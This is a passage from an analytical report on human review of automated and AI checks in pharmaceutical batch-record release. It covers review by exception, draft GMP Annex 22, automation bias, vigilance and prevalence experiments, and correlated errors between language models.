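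Three Mile Island is a counterexample. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed open, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. The operators had the flexibility that automation lacked, but they used it to override a safety system that was working. Elish attributes their decisions to incorrect information, so more training in judgment would not have been enough on its own.

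Language models weaken this reason somewhat because they can interpret unexpected comments, though not reliably. A person can recognise an unusual event only if they see it, so this reason supports having people read operators' comments, or having operators raise concerns directly, more than having a final reviewer who sees only exceptions.

Conformal prediction, which Sterz and colleagues describe, is meant to send difficult cases to people automatically. A model gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability, such as 95%. If the set for a deviation contained only "minor", the software could accept that grade, but if it also contained "major", a person would choose between them. Researchers have found that restricting people's choices to such a set improves accuracy on certain tasks. However, the guarantee holds on average for cases like those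 used to calibrate the method. It offers little protection when an event is unlike any of those cases, because the model could give a single wrong answer and the event would never reach a person.

### People can question whether the data are honest

Someone who invents a drying temperature will usually choose one within the limits, so a rule that checks limits will accept it. Software with access only to the batch record cannot use outside knowledge or investigate further, but a human reviewer can do both. She might know that the dryer was out of service that afternoon, or wonder how one operator weighed eleven ingredients in four minutes. She can also go to the production area, look at the equipment log and question the operator.

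Software has a different advantage because it can compare thousands of records. If someone copied a data file, two batches made a year apart might have drying curves that match to the last decimal place, but a person reading either record alone would see an ordinary curve. The grading errors in Bhandari's case were mistakes, not fraud, but they too were visible only across many records.

People are also worse at spotting fabrication than they may think. Rayner cites a study in which expert reviewers read scientific abstracts, knowing that AI had fabricated some of them. They were looking for the fakes but still missed about one in three. The figure doesn't transfer directly to batch records, because abstracts are short and have no equipment log to check against. But it is a reason not to rely on a reviewer's sense that a text looks genuine.

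It is probably best for software to search for suspicious patterns and for people to investigate them. The investigators need time, access to the original data and the authority to stop a release while they work. They also need independence, because a manager who has pressed staff to falsify a record could press a reviewer to accept it. This is partly why the quality unit is separate from production, and the software cannot replace that separation.

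### Human review makes up for limited testing

Some models are very hard to test in advance, and a person who checks each output can catch errors that testing missed. Drapeau explains why language models are a difficult case:

- A firm usually can't inspect the training data, so it can't prove that its test cases were not among them.
- When a model explains an answer, the explanation is more generated text and may not describe how the model reached the answer.
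- A model can assign a high probability to a fluent sentence that is false.
- A vendor may change a model that it hosts without the customer being able to see the change.

In its clauses on operator responsibility, Draft Annex 22 accepts that human review can compensate for less testing. Drapeau describes this as an inverse relationship, in which less assurance about the model requires more assurance about the person.

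The obvious objection to requiring a human is that somebody then has to prove the reviewer is good at the job. Bhandari calls this the harder half of the trade-off, because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. Drapeau adds that most organisations have never measured the error rate of their current human process.

Drapeau proposes qualifying AI review in the way sterile manufacturers test aseptic processes. In an aseptic process simulation, or media fill, operators run the filling process with a growth medium in place of the drug, and the medium reveals any contamination. This tests the room, the equipment and the operators' technique together. AI review would likewise be qualified for a particular person using a particular version of a system on a particular task, and a change in any of these would require a reassessment. Reviewers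 would have to detect specific failures, not only complete a course on AI risks. These failures include a fabricated reference, an unsupported claim about the cause of a deviation, an altered fact, or a model doing something outside its intended use.

This is sensible but would take a lot of work, because the earlier sample-size calculation applies to people as well as models. To show a sensitivity of at least 90% with 95% confidence, a reviewer would have to catch 29 out of 29 fabricated references. Testing all four failures this way would take 116 faulty documents per reviewer, plus good documents to hide them among. A firm could test its reviewers as a group, but the result would not identify a weak individual. Human review can therefore compensate for limited testing of a model only if the firm does much of the missing testing on its reviewers instead.

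### The case for relaxing the limits on generative AI

Industry bodies accept human accountability but object to the draft excluding whole classes of model from critical work. According to meeting notes published by EMA (2026), European industry associations asked regulators in February 2026 for "a more flexible approach to the use of AI in GMP", including the possible use of generative AI in critical applications "if supported by a robust risk-based framework". In *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, IFPMA, the international association of research-based drug makers, describes the draft as "worded very prescriptively and restrictively".

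IFPMA suggests that regulators may hold digital tools to higher standards than people because the tools are less familiar. Drapeau, who is not writing for an industry body, makes a related point: "Nobody responds to human variability by demanding that people become deterministic." GMP instead controls that variability through procedures, training and monitoring. He is right that repeatability alone is a poor measure of safety, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. But a fair comparison requires data on people, and IFPMA acknowledges that measuring human performance is a challenge. A fault in a shared model can also affect every site that uses it, whereas one tired reviewer makes errors on a single shift.

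The other main objection is that human review slows release. A batch of 400,000 tablets would supply about 13,000 patients for a month at one tablet a day, but they can't receive it while it waits for review. Delay can harm patients if the product is in shortage, but if warehouses are full, it mostly ties up money in stock. IFPMA gives the example of visual inspection of injectable drugs, where manual inspection can create a bottleneck and conventional automated inspection often rejects good product. IFPMA says that deep learning, a type of trained model, could reduce false rejects and prevent delays.

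But that example doesn't support much relaxation. An inspection model with fixed parameters and repeatable outputs would already be within the draft's scope. IFPMA's only generative example is proposing text for reports and summaries, with trained people involved, and the draft allows this where the work is non-critical. IFPMA gives no figures for how much time a language model would save in a critical use, or how many errors it would make. It also concedes "an inherent risk that human oversight will erode", and recommends training reviewers and making their responsibility clear. Some delay may even be deliberate. *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists adding friction among the roles a human can play in an automated process.

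The February notes record no regulatory position on industry's requests, and report about 1,300 comments on draft Annex 22. In May, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' working group, told O'Connell (2026) in an interview (*What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*) that the drafters were considering a change of approach. He said the text might depend less on whether a model is deterministic or probabilistic, and more on its impact on product quality and patients and on how firms could reduce the risks.

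EMA then asked experts what human oversight would still be necessary where firms had guardrails, which are controls that block or flag a model's bad outputs. It also asked whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI under any combination of guardrails and oversight. These questions matter because if guardrails remove most errors, the prevalence effect may make a reviewer more likely to miss the rest.

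EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics, including human oversight, to speakers from industry associations. EMA had also invited academics and regulators, and asked the speakers to report disagreements among the experts. But most of the people presenting the evidence on how much oversight to require came from organisations whose members would have to pay for it. EMA had expected a final text by the end of 2026, but at the start of November the published draft still contained the exclusion, and no decision had replaced it.

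Basing the requirement for human review on impact rather than type of model would be reasonable, provided firms had to show that their models and reviewers together find enough errors. Without that condition, a firm could call its approach "risk-based" when it has only added a human signature to a model it has not tested well.

### Can a human requirement make a bad tool acceptable?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, others stress human discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes from the available research that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies therefore give false reassurance about flawed tools and shift responsibility from the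 officials and vendors who chose a tool to the staff who use it.

One of Green's examples is from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had decided to use it. Green argues that a tool that needs constant correction should be improved or no longer used.

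Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for citing a "human in the loop" as reassurance. They point out that adding a person can remove legal protections even if the person changes nothing, because some rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing.

Green studied courts, police and welfare agencies, not drug makers, and part of his argument doesn't apply to batch records. He says that even perfect oversight could legitimise a tool that violates rights, such as mass surveillance, but finding errors in batch records raises no comparable objection. His point about false reassurance does apply directly to draft Annex 22, which would let a firm test a model less if a human makes the decision, though the firm would then have to monitor that person. Green's criticism applies more strongly to the draft's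 allowance for generative AI in non-critical work, because a vendor may call a use non-critical on the grounds that someone will check the output.

The replies to Green mostly accept his evidence but disagree about how much to conclude from it. Sterz and colleagues consider the research mixed and want to create the conditions under which oversight works. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to govern the whole human-in-the-loop system, choosing the human's role deliberately and designing the rest around it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a framework for making human oversight effective. None of these supports adding a reviewer and assuming the problem is solved.

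Green does not want to leave algorithms to run alone. He says whether human oversight can be improved is "an open empirical question", and he would match the human role to the decision. A decision that needs little discretion could be mostly or wholly automated if the algorithm is trustworthy, and too much human involvement could make the decision worse. People should make decisions that need a lot of discretion, with an algorithm involved only if research shows a benefit. In batch review, checking a yield against fixed limits is the first kind of decision, and judging whether damp granules could harm patients is the second. The law requires a person to give the final approval in either case.

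Green would also require evidence before an agency adopts a tool. Developers would test how ordinary people use it, then how practitioners use it, and the agency would keep monitoring practitioners after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's case. Public approval would be difficult for drug makers, whose manufacturing records are largely confidential, but inspectors could do part of this job. They could ask a firm to show, before it relies on a model, that its reviewers find at least as many errors with the model as without it.

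## How an error gets past review by exception

An error can get past review by exception because the software doesn't flag it, so nobody reads the entry, or because the person who reviews it makes the wrong decision. Some errors show up only when someone compares many batches, so even a careful reader of a single record would miss them.

### Errors that raise no exception

The faulty dryer probe produces a wrong but plausible input. It reports 60 degrees when the air is at 58, and the software passes the reading because 60 is within the limits. Typing errors can have the same effect. Suppose the instructions call for 24.5 to 25.5 kg of an ingredient, the scale shows 24.2 kg and the operator types 25.2. PIC/S's draft Annex 11 calls for systems that check whether critical data entered by hand are plausible, for example against an expected range, but 25.2 kg would pass a range check. PIC/S's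 *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (2021), a non-binding guide for inspectors, expects a second operator or validated software to verify every such entry. A second operator standing at the scale could catch the wrong digit, but software that checks only the range could not.

Automatic control can make a fault even harder to find. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that a controller can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects until it can no longer keep up. If a dryer's filter slowly clogs, for instance, the controller runs the fan faster to keep the air flow on target. The batch records show normal air flow for months, and a reviewer could detect the problem only from the fan speed, if the records include it.

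Other events get through because no rule covers them. In sterile manufacturing, for example, staff may decontaminate equipment with hydrogen peroxide vapour before filling, and rules can check the concentration, temperature and exposure time. All three can be correct even when a hose resting against a wall keeps the vapour off the surface beneath it. *The Hidden Contamination Hazards*, a practitioner's blog post about an FDA warning letter to the manufacturer Catalent, reports that the FDA identified such covered surfaces as a source of contamination.

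Sometimes nobody could write the rule because the system didn't capture the data it would need. The PIC/S guide gives the example of four raw materials going into a mixing vessel. If the order of addition is critical, the system should record each addition with its own time. If it records all four under a single time, no one can check whether the operator added them in the right order, either with a rule or by reading the record.

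Values that are each within limits can be abnormal in combination. Suppose a dryer normally runs at 60 degrees for 40 minutes with an air flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour, and the lower limits are 55 degrees, 35 minutes and 950 cubic metres an hour. If the granules are at about 30 degrees, the heat available to dry them is roughly proportional to the air flow multiplied by the time and by the difference between the air temperature and 30 degrees. A batch run at all three lower limits would get about 31% less heat than usual and could come out damp, but it would raise no exception.

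Bosshard and colleagues argue that most of the record can go unread because a process operating within its specifications needs no special review. This is sound only if the firm has shown that the limits are safe in combination, which takes more work than testing each limit with everything else at its normal value. A trained model could flag the unusual combination. So could a written rule on the moisture of the finished granules, if the sample came from a damp part of the batch.

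A rule can also stop working because someone has changed an alarm limit or delay. For example, an engineer tired of brief, harmless alarms might increase the delay before a temperature alarm sounds from one minute to ten, so an eight-minute excursion would raise no alarm. The draft annex would require both limits and delays to stay within validated specifications. It also calls for periodic reviews to assess the combined effect of several changes, including those in other systems, and to look for unapproved changes. The current annex has no section on alarms (PharmOut, *Annex 11 Computerised Systems in Consultation*, 2025), so these safeguards are mostly still proposals.

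The software can also apply an unaltered limit to the wrong product. In Pharmaceutical Online's *You Can't CAPA What You Can't Locate* (2026), the consultant Kayla Britt describes an AI agent that checks a process value against a current, approved document for a different strength of the medicine. The value is outside the limit for the batch but inside the limit for the other strength, so the agent doesn't send the record for review, and quality assurance approves it without reviewing it. Britt's scenario is hypothetical, but it shows why such errors can be hard to fix. Investigators who conclude that "the agent missed the excursion" haven't found the cause, which could be the way the firm links documents to products. Retraining the reviewer wouldn't help, because the reviewer never received the record.

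### Errors that a reviewer sees and passes

A model can rank a serious deviation as minor and so send it to the wrong people. *Transforming Pharmaceutical Quality with GAMP® AI Guardrails* (Stoop and Walia, 2026) proposes a system in which a language model extracts the type of deviation and signs of its severity from a report. The system then multiplies three scores, each from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection. A product of 100 or more puts the deviation in the most urgent category, and 50 to 99 puts it in the next one.

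Stoop and Walia give the example of a batch of sterile injections with visible particles. It scores 10 for severity, 3 for occurrence because such events are rare, and 2 for detection because inspectors found the particles before release. Multiplying these gives only 60, so the score alone would rank the deviation too low. Stoop and Walia avoid this with an additional rule that automatically puts any critical threat to patients in the top category.

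That rule corrects the arithmetic but still depends on the severity being right. If the report mentioned "a speck near the stopper" and the system gave it a severity of 4, the product would be 24 and the rule wouldn't apply. A person would still check the deviation in routine review, but senior quality staff and specialists wouldn't look at it immediately. The classifier Bhandari described made errors of this kind at one site, and its human approvers accepted them.

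Reviewers can also dismiss a true flag because it resembles many false ones. Suppose the clocks on the blender and the weighing station differ by three minutes, so the software regularly reports steps out of order. Reviewers learn to close these exceptions with the comment "clock difference". When an operator actually adds the lubricant too early, the exception looks the same, and a reviewer closes it with the same comment. Draft Annex 11 would have firms look for trends in their alarm logs, and a long run of identical comments is a trend worth investigating. Fixing the clocks would be better than telling reviewers to be more careful.

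An AI-drafted deviation report can read well but omit or invent a fact. Stoop and Walia would require every factual claim in a model's output to link to a source document, and would flag any claim without a valid link. This should catch many invented facts. But it can't catch an omission, because every sentence in a report can have a source even if the report leaves out an operator's remark about sticking powder. They also accept earlier investigations as sources if quality assurance has approved them. If one of those named the wrong cause, the model could repeat the mistake with a valid citation.

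Reports written by people have similar faults. *The Kafkaesque Quality System*, another practitioner's blog post, describes a hypothetical case in which investigators blame an operator for not following the procedure, retrain everyone and confirm six months later that staff completed every action. The operator, if asked, would give a different account. A language model that drafts from the documents alone would probably produce the same report faster. An investigator would have to talk to the operator to learn what the report leaves out.

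### Patterns across batches

Suppose the dryer probe's reading drifts upward by a tenth of a degree each month. After 20 months it reads two degrees high, although no batch looks different from the one before. Yields might fall over the same period from 98.4% to 97.7%, 96.9% and 96.0%, all above the 95.0% limit. Someone has to plot the values together to see these trends, because a rule that checks one batch at a time wouldn't flag them and a person who reads one record in full would have no reason to object.

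A firm can also come to regard faulty data as normal. Britt warns that a system can silently absorb data defects, which then look like ordinary chance variation. If the two hundred batches used to train a model all came from a dryer with a bad probe, the model would treat that dryer's readings as typical. It might then flag the first batch made after someone installed a working probe.

### How many defects get through

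Three rates determine the share of defective records that a review misses. One is the software's sensitivity, *s*. Reviewers recognise a share *f* of the defective records that the software has flagged, and a share *u* of those it hasn't. They therefore find *s* × *f* of all defective records with the help of flags and (1 − *s*) × *u* without them, which leaves:

**share missed = 1 − *s* × *f* − (1 − *s*) × *u***

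Under review by exception, nobody reads the unflagged records, so *u* is zero. Total detection is then *s* × *f*, which cannot exceed *s* no matter how good the reviewers are. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) uses an equivalent formula for breast screening, where a computer marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient.

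In this example, which uses invented numbers, a plant makes 1,000 batches, and 20 of the records contain a defect that should stop or delay release. The software has a sensitivity of 0.9, so it flags 18 of the 20. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 980 sound records, or 98, so the reviewers' queue holds 116 records. The table compares this with having people read every record, with or without the software.

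| Arrangement | Records people read | Defects found | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by exception, *f* = 0.9 | 116 | 16.2 | 3.8 |
| Review by exception, *f* = 0.7 | 116 | 12.6 | 7.4 |
| Full reading without software, 80% detection | 1,000 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| Full reading beside software, *f* = 0.9, *u* = 0.8 | 1,000 | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| Full reading beside software, *f* = 0.9, *u* = 0.3 | 1,000 | 16.8 | 3.2 |

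In the last row, automation bias has reduced *u* from 0.8 to 0.3. Full reading still misses fewer defects than review by exception, but people read 884 more records to find 0.6 more defects. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the defects could do to patients.

On these numbers, the reviewers' accuracy on flagged records, *f*, matters as much as the software's sensitivity, *s*. When *f* falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the number of missed defects almost doubles although the software is unchanged. A firm therefore needs to know *f* as well as the *s* that a vendor quotes. The difference between 3.8 and 4.0 missed defects is too small to favour either arrangement. These are averages, and if each defect has an independent 19% chance of escaping, the count for any 20 defects will typically differ from the average by nearly two.

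The example says nothing about how well real reviewers perform, which only measurement can establish. It also leaves out several complications:

- It counts all defects equally, although damp granules could harm patients and a missing initial usually wouldn't.
- It treats a flagged record as a flagged defect. If the software flags a late signature and the same record contains a wrong weight, a reviewer who opens only the signature won't find the weight.
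- It holds *f* constant as false alarms increase. In practice, a reviewer with 98 false alarms among 116 records may become quicker to dismiss the next one.
- It assumes that the firm knows *s*, although a generative model's measured sensitivity could be too high if its training data included the test cases.

Strigini and colleagues add that the rates can affect one another. Reviewers may become less attentive as the software improves, so a firm that raises *s* can't assume *f* and *u* will stay the same. The researchers consider the formula reliable for small changes to a system but much less reliable for large ones.

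### Why two checks can miss the same errors

Two checkers' errors are correlated when they tend to miss the same cases. Strigini and colleagues show that if two checkers work separately, the share of errors both will miss is the product of their individual miss rates plus a covariance term, which measures how far the same cases are difficult for both. In an invented example, the software misses 10% of defects and a person misses 20%, so the product is 2%. If the covariance is 0.03, 5% of defects get past both. The covariance can also be negative, which means that each checker is good at what the other finds hard.

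Strigini and colleagues illustrate the effect with hypothetical but realistic rates, in which 90% of cancers are easy to detect and 10% are difficult. The computer misses 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones, or about 10% overall. Of the cancers the computer misses, the reader also misses 18% of the easy ones and 90% of the difficult ones. The reader therefore misses 46% of the computer's misses, because 39% of them are difficult cancers. Averaging the reader's two rates over all cancers would give only 25%, because just 10% of all cancers are difficult. A firm that measured *u* on a typical mix of defects would overestimate it for the same reason.

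Their example also suggests improving the software on difficult cancers before easy ones. Reducing the computer's misses tenfold on easy cancers lowers the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, since readers find most of those cancers anyway. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, although they are much rarer. This applies only if people look at everything. Under review by exception, nobody catches an easy error that the software misses, so a firm still needs software that detects missing signatures, even though any reader who looked would notice them.

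In batch review, errors are often correlated because the checks share an input, such as the faulty probe's reading or a wrong limit in the master record. Measuring the granules' moisture again provides separate evidence, so it is a more independent check than having another person read the same documents.

An AI model used to check another may miss its errors, because models share errors as well. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models from different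 companies. A model that graded others tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Those figures come from exam questions, so they can't be used to predict how many batch errors two models would both miss. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that choosing a different kind of model doesn't solve the problem. The study compared language models with decision models, another type of AI judge, on grading work against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and sending cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. The study could not separate the possible causes, which included overly literal reading and similar training.

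Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. Contradictions are more useful, because if one model classifies a deviation as critical and another classifies it as minor, at least one of them is wrong. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models don't contradict each other when they consistently make the same error. For example, two models that both accept the probe's reading would agree on every batch.

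### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about people who supervise automated process plants and aircraft. The main irony she describes is that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operator ends up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often the hardest ones, and little support for doing them.

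Automation also removes the practice that those tasks require. Bainbridge argued that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they acquire this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that automated plants of the time were relying on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have.

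The same could happen in batch review. A reviewer who spent ten years reading full records knows what an ordinary drying curve looks like and can judge whether an exception matters. A new reviewer in the example sees only 116 of 1,000 records, all selected because something looked odd. She gets plenty of practice, but mostly at dismissing false alarms. A firm might not notice the loss of skill until its experienced reviewers retire, because *f* would remain high until then.

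Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor automation well. Citing laboratory studies, she wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and she asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. In batch review, a failed exception rule can leave the queue empty, just as it would be in a week with no exceptions. Requiring a log doesn't solve this, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are." A reviewer could likewise sign an empty exception list without noticing that a rule had failed.

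Part of Bainbridge's argument fits batch review less well. The operators she described might have to take over a plant within seconds, using manual skills that had faded. A batch reviewer can put the batch on hold, fetch the original data and ask a colleague. Reviewers can still lose knowledge, but they have time to make up for some of it. Her paper is also a short argument that draws on other people's studies, and it didn't measure how quickly skill declines.

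*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that rely on technology, concluded that machines had become faster and more reliable but her ironies remained. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend her idea in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, arguing that the usual remedies, including training, procedures and further automation, can also make a problem worse. For instance, a firm that adds a rule after every missed exception may create more false alarms, and so miss more exceptions.

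Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that wasn't feasible. Reviewers could do the equivalent by regularly reading some complete records, which would be easy to arrange. She also noted that frequent alarms keep operators in practice, so the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. A firm that avoids 884 readings should expect to spend some of the time saved on keeping its reviewers competent.

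### When review by exception should beat full reading

Review by exception finds more defects than unaided full reading if *s* × *f* is greater than the share that full readers would find, where *s* is the share of defects the software flags (its sensitivity) and *f* is the share of those flagged defects that reviewers recognise as real. If full readers find 80% and the software has a sensitivity of 0.9, reviewers must recognise at least 89% of the flagged defects to match them. With a sensitivity of 0.99, they need to recognise only 81%. If the software flags fewer than 80% of defects, review by exception will do worse even if reviewers recognise every defect it flags.

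The condition is easiest to meet when most defects are ones that software detects almost perfectly, such as missing signatures, expired materials and values outside fixed limits. It also helps if data come directly from calibrated instruments, the process is stable, and the firm has tested its limits in combination. Long, repetitive records also favour review by exception, because people are likely to read them poorly. New products, handwritten entries and important free-text comments favour full reading. So does a high rate of false alarms, unless the firm can reduce it without losing sensitivity.

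Full reading alongside the software can find more defects than either method alone, but the extra work may make reviewers worse at judging the flags. With *s* at 0.9 and *u* at 0.3, reading the unflagged records finds another 3% of all defects. If the extra work lowers *f* by more than about 3.3 percentage points, the firm finds fewer defects overall. Correlated errors strengthen the case against full reading, because they reduce *u* on exactly the records that the software failed to flag. A firm with a fixed number of reviewers could therefore do better by giving them more time on fewer records.

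Firms can use review by exception for some parts of a record and full reading for others. Suppose software flags 99.9% of missing signatures and reviewers confirm 98% of those flags, so that about 98% of missing signatures are caught. Few people would match that by reading. If the same software flags only 40% of the operator comments that signal a real problem, review by exception can find no more than 40% of them. It would then make sense to have software check the signatures and a person read every comment. Reading a random sample of the remaining unflagged entries would raise *u* only slightly, but it would help the firm check its estimate of *s*.

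## Experiments on people checking automated systems

Whether review by exception finds as many defects as full reading depends largely on two rates: *f*, the share of flagged defects that reviewers recognise, and *u*, the share of unflagged defects they find when they read everything. Psychologists have measured similar rates since the 1940s, though with radar displays, flight simulators and X-rays instead of batch records. More recently, researchers have tested doctors who receive advice from AI. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, warns that keeping a human in the loop assumes people will review AI-generated content effectively and consistently, which "does not always hold true", and the experiments give some idea of when it does.

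### Watching for rare signals

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why people on watch missed signals. In his Clock Test, published in 1948, participants spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps, and reported when it made a double jump. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly. The test was the first laboratory demonstration of this decline, called the vigilance decrement, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit is based on research of this kind.

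Psychologists still disagree about why detections fall. Some blame monotony, which lets attention wander, and others blame the mental effort of watching, which wears people out. Detections can also fall because people notice as much as before but become less willing to report doubtful signals. A batch reviewer may notice an odd drying curve but no longer query it, which is a different problem from failing to notice it.

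The double jump in Mackworth's Clock Test lasted only a moment, whereas a reviewer can reread a page of a batch record or take a break. The test therefore probably overstates how quickly reviewers get worse at spotting errors. It more closely matches the work of someone watching a live process on a control screen.

In a study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants flew a simulated aircraft, tracking a target and managing fuel, while supervising an automated system that looked for faults and sometimes missed them. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and varied for others. Those with constant reliability were much worse at catching the faults the system missed, which the researchers called complacency. Reviewers whose software has worked steadily for months have the same kind of experience as the constant-reliability group.

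In a further experiment, participants only had to monitor the automation. They detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether its reliability was constant or variable. This suggests that complacency depends on having other work to do as well as on trusting the machine. A reviewer who also answers calls from production and closes deviations is more like the participants who also had to fly the aircraft.

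### When the aid is silent or wrong

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested whether people miss more events with an automated aid than without one. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving circle, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of the 100 events, the aid was right about 88, silent about six and wrong about six. The researchers told participants that the aid could fail in both ways but that the other instruments were always accurate.

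Skitka distinguishes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid fails to detect it, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. Of the six silent events, participants with the aid missed 2.44 on average, and those without it missed 0.18. The aid therefore reduced the equivalent of *u* from 97% to 59%. Participants with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

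They did this even though they underrated the aid, estimating on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Overestimating the aid therefore can't explain their errors, and a firm shouldn't expect to prevent such errors just by telling reviewers that the software is fallible.

The aid still raised the total score from 83.7 correct responses out of 100 to 88.7. It increased correct responses by about 11 on the events it got right, but reduced them by about two on the events where it was silent and about four on those where it was wrong. If participants had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on about 20% of events, with half of them silent and half wrong. But a total score, like the defect counts in the earlier example of 1,000 batches, doesn't reflect how serious each error is.

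Not every experiment finds this effect. The results of a 1989 air traffic control simulation did not support the researchers' expectation that people would be worse at noticing conflicts between aircraft when a computer aid failed than when they had no aid.

Later work found that some people make commission errors because they don't check all the other information, some because they discount information that contradicts the aid, and others because they look at the contradictory reading without taking it in. Software that forces a reviewer to open the drying chart before signing would help only with the first problem.

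### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) measured the prevalence effect with images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. Observers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The researchers proposed that people give up each search sooner when they keep correctly answering "no target". In the conference abstract *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) states that low prevalence usually reduces false alarms as well as correct detections. This suggests that people also want more evidence before they report a target.

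In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff asked whether observers had failed to see the targets or had only answered too fast. Twenty young adults searched arrays of blurred grey objects for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The table gives this group's miss rates before and after corrections.

| Arrays containing a tool | Missed by the group without a correction key | Missed by the group with the key, before corrections | Missed by the group with the key, after corrections |
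|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When people could correct their answers, prevalence no longer had a statistically significant effect. They had often noticed the tool just after answering that there was none. This is encouraging for batch review, because a reviewer can reopen a record before signing it. However, each group had only ten people, and even after corrections they missed more than twice as many tools at the two lower rates as at 50%. The experiment could therefore have failed to detect a smaller prevalence effect.

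Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that rarity explains why radiologists miss tumours. Observers in the experiment answered in under three seconds on average, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and batch reviewers work more slowly still. Fleck and Mitroff also cite Gur and colleagues (2003), who found that prevalence had no significant effect on the accuracy of radiologists' readings.

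Mitroff's later work is less reassuring. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports results from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff's explanation is that searchers respond to how often each particular item appears and neglect the rarest. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, in which case rarity explains only part of the gap.

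If the same is true of batch records, seeing exceptions regularly won't keep reviewers alert to every type of error. Reviewers who see missing initials every day could still miss a limit taken from the wrong product's document, an error they might see once in several years. Firms would have to measure *f* and *u* separately for rare and serious errors.

People can also widen a category as clear examples of it become rare. This effect is called prevalence-induced concept change, and Cox contrasts it with missed targets. Staff at a well-run plant might start to grade trivial deviations as major, which would waste time but would be safer than grading major deviations as trivial.

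### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Batch reviewers search for faults, but when software proposes a grade for a deviation, they also have to decide whether to accept it. Experiments with clinicians are a closer match for that decision. In one of the best known, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

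The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the moderately experienced, the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for the very experienced, 82.3% and 45.5%. None of these figures is for mammograms rated without a suggestion, so each gap combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The harm alone was therefore smaller than the gap.

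A simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals did compare AI advice with an unaided baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below the baseline, while correct advice increased the "probability" of an accurate decision tenfold. The tenfold increase must be in the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise that much.

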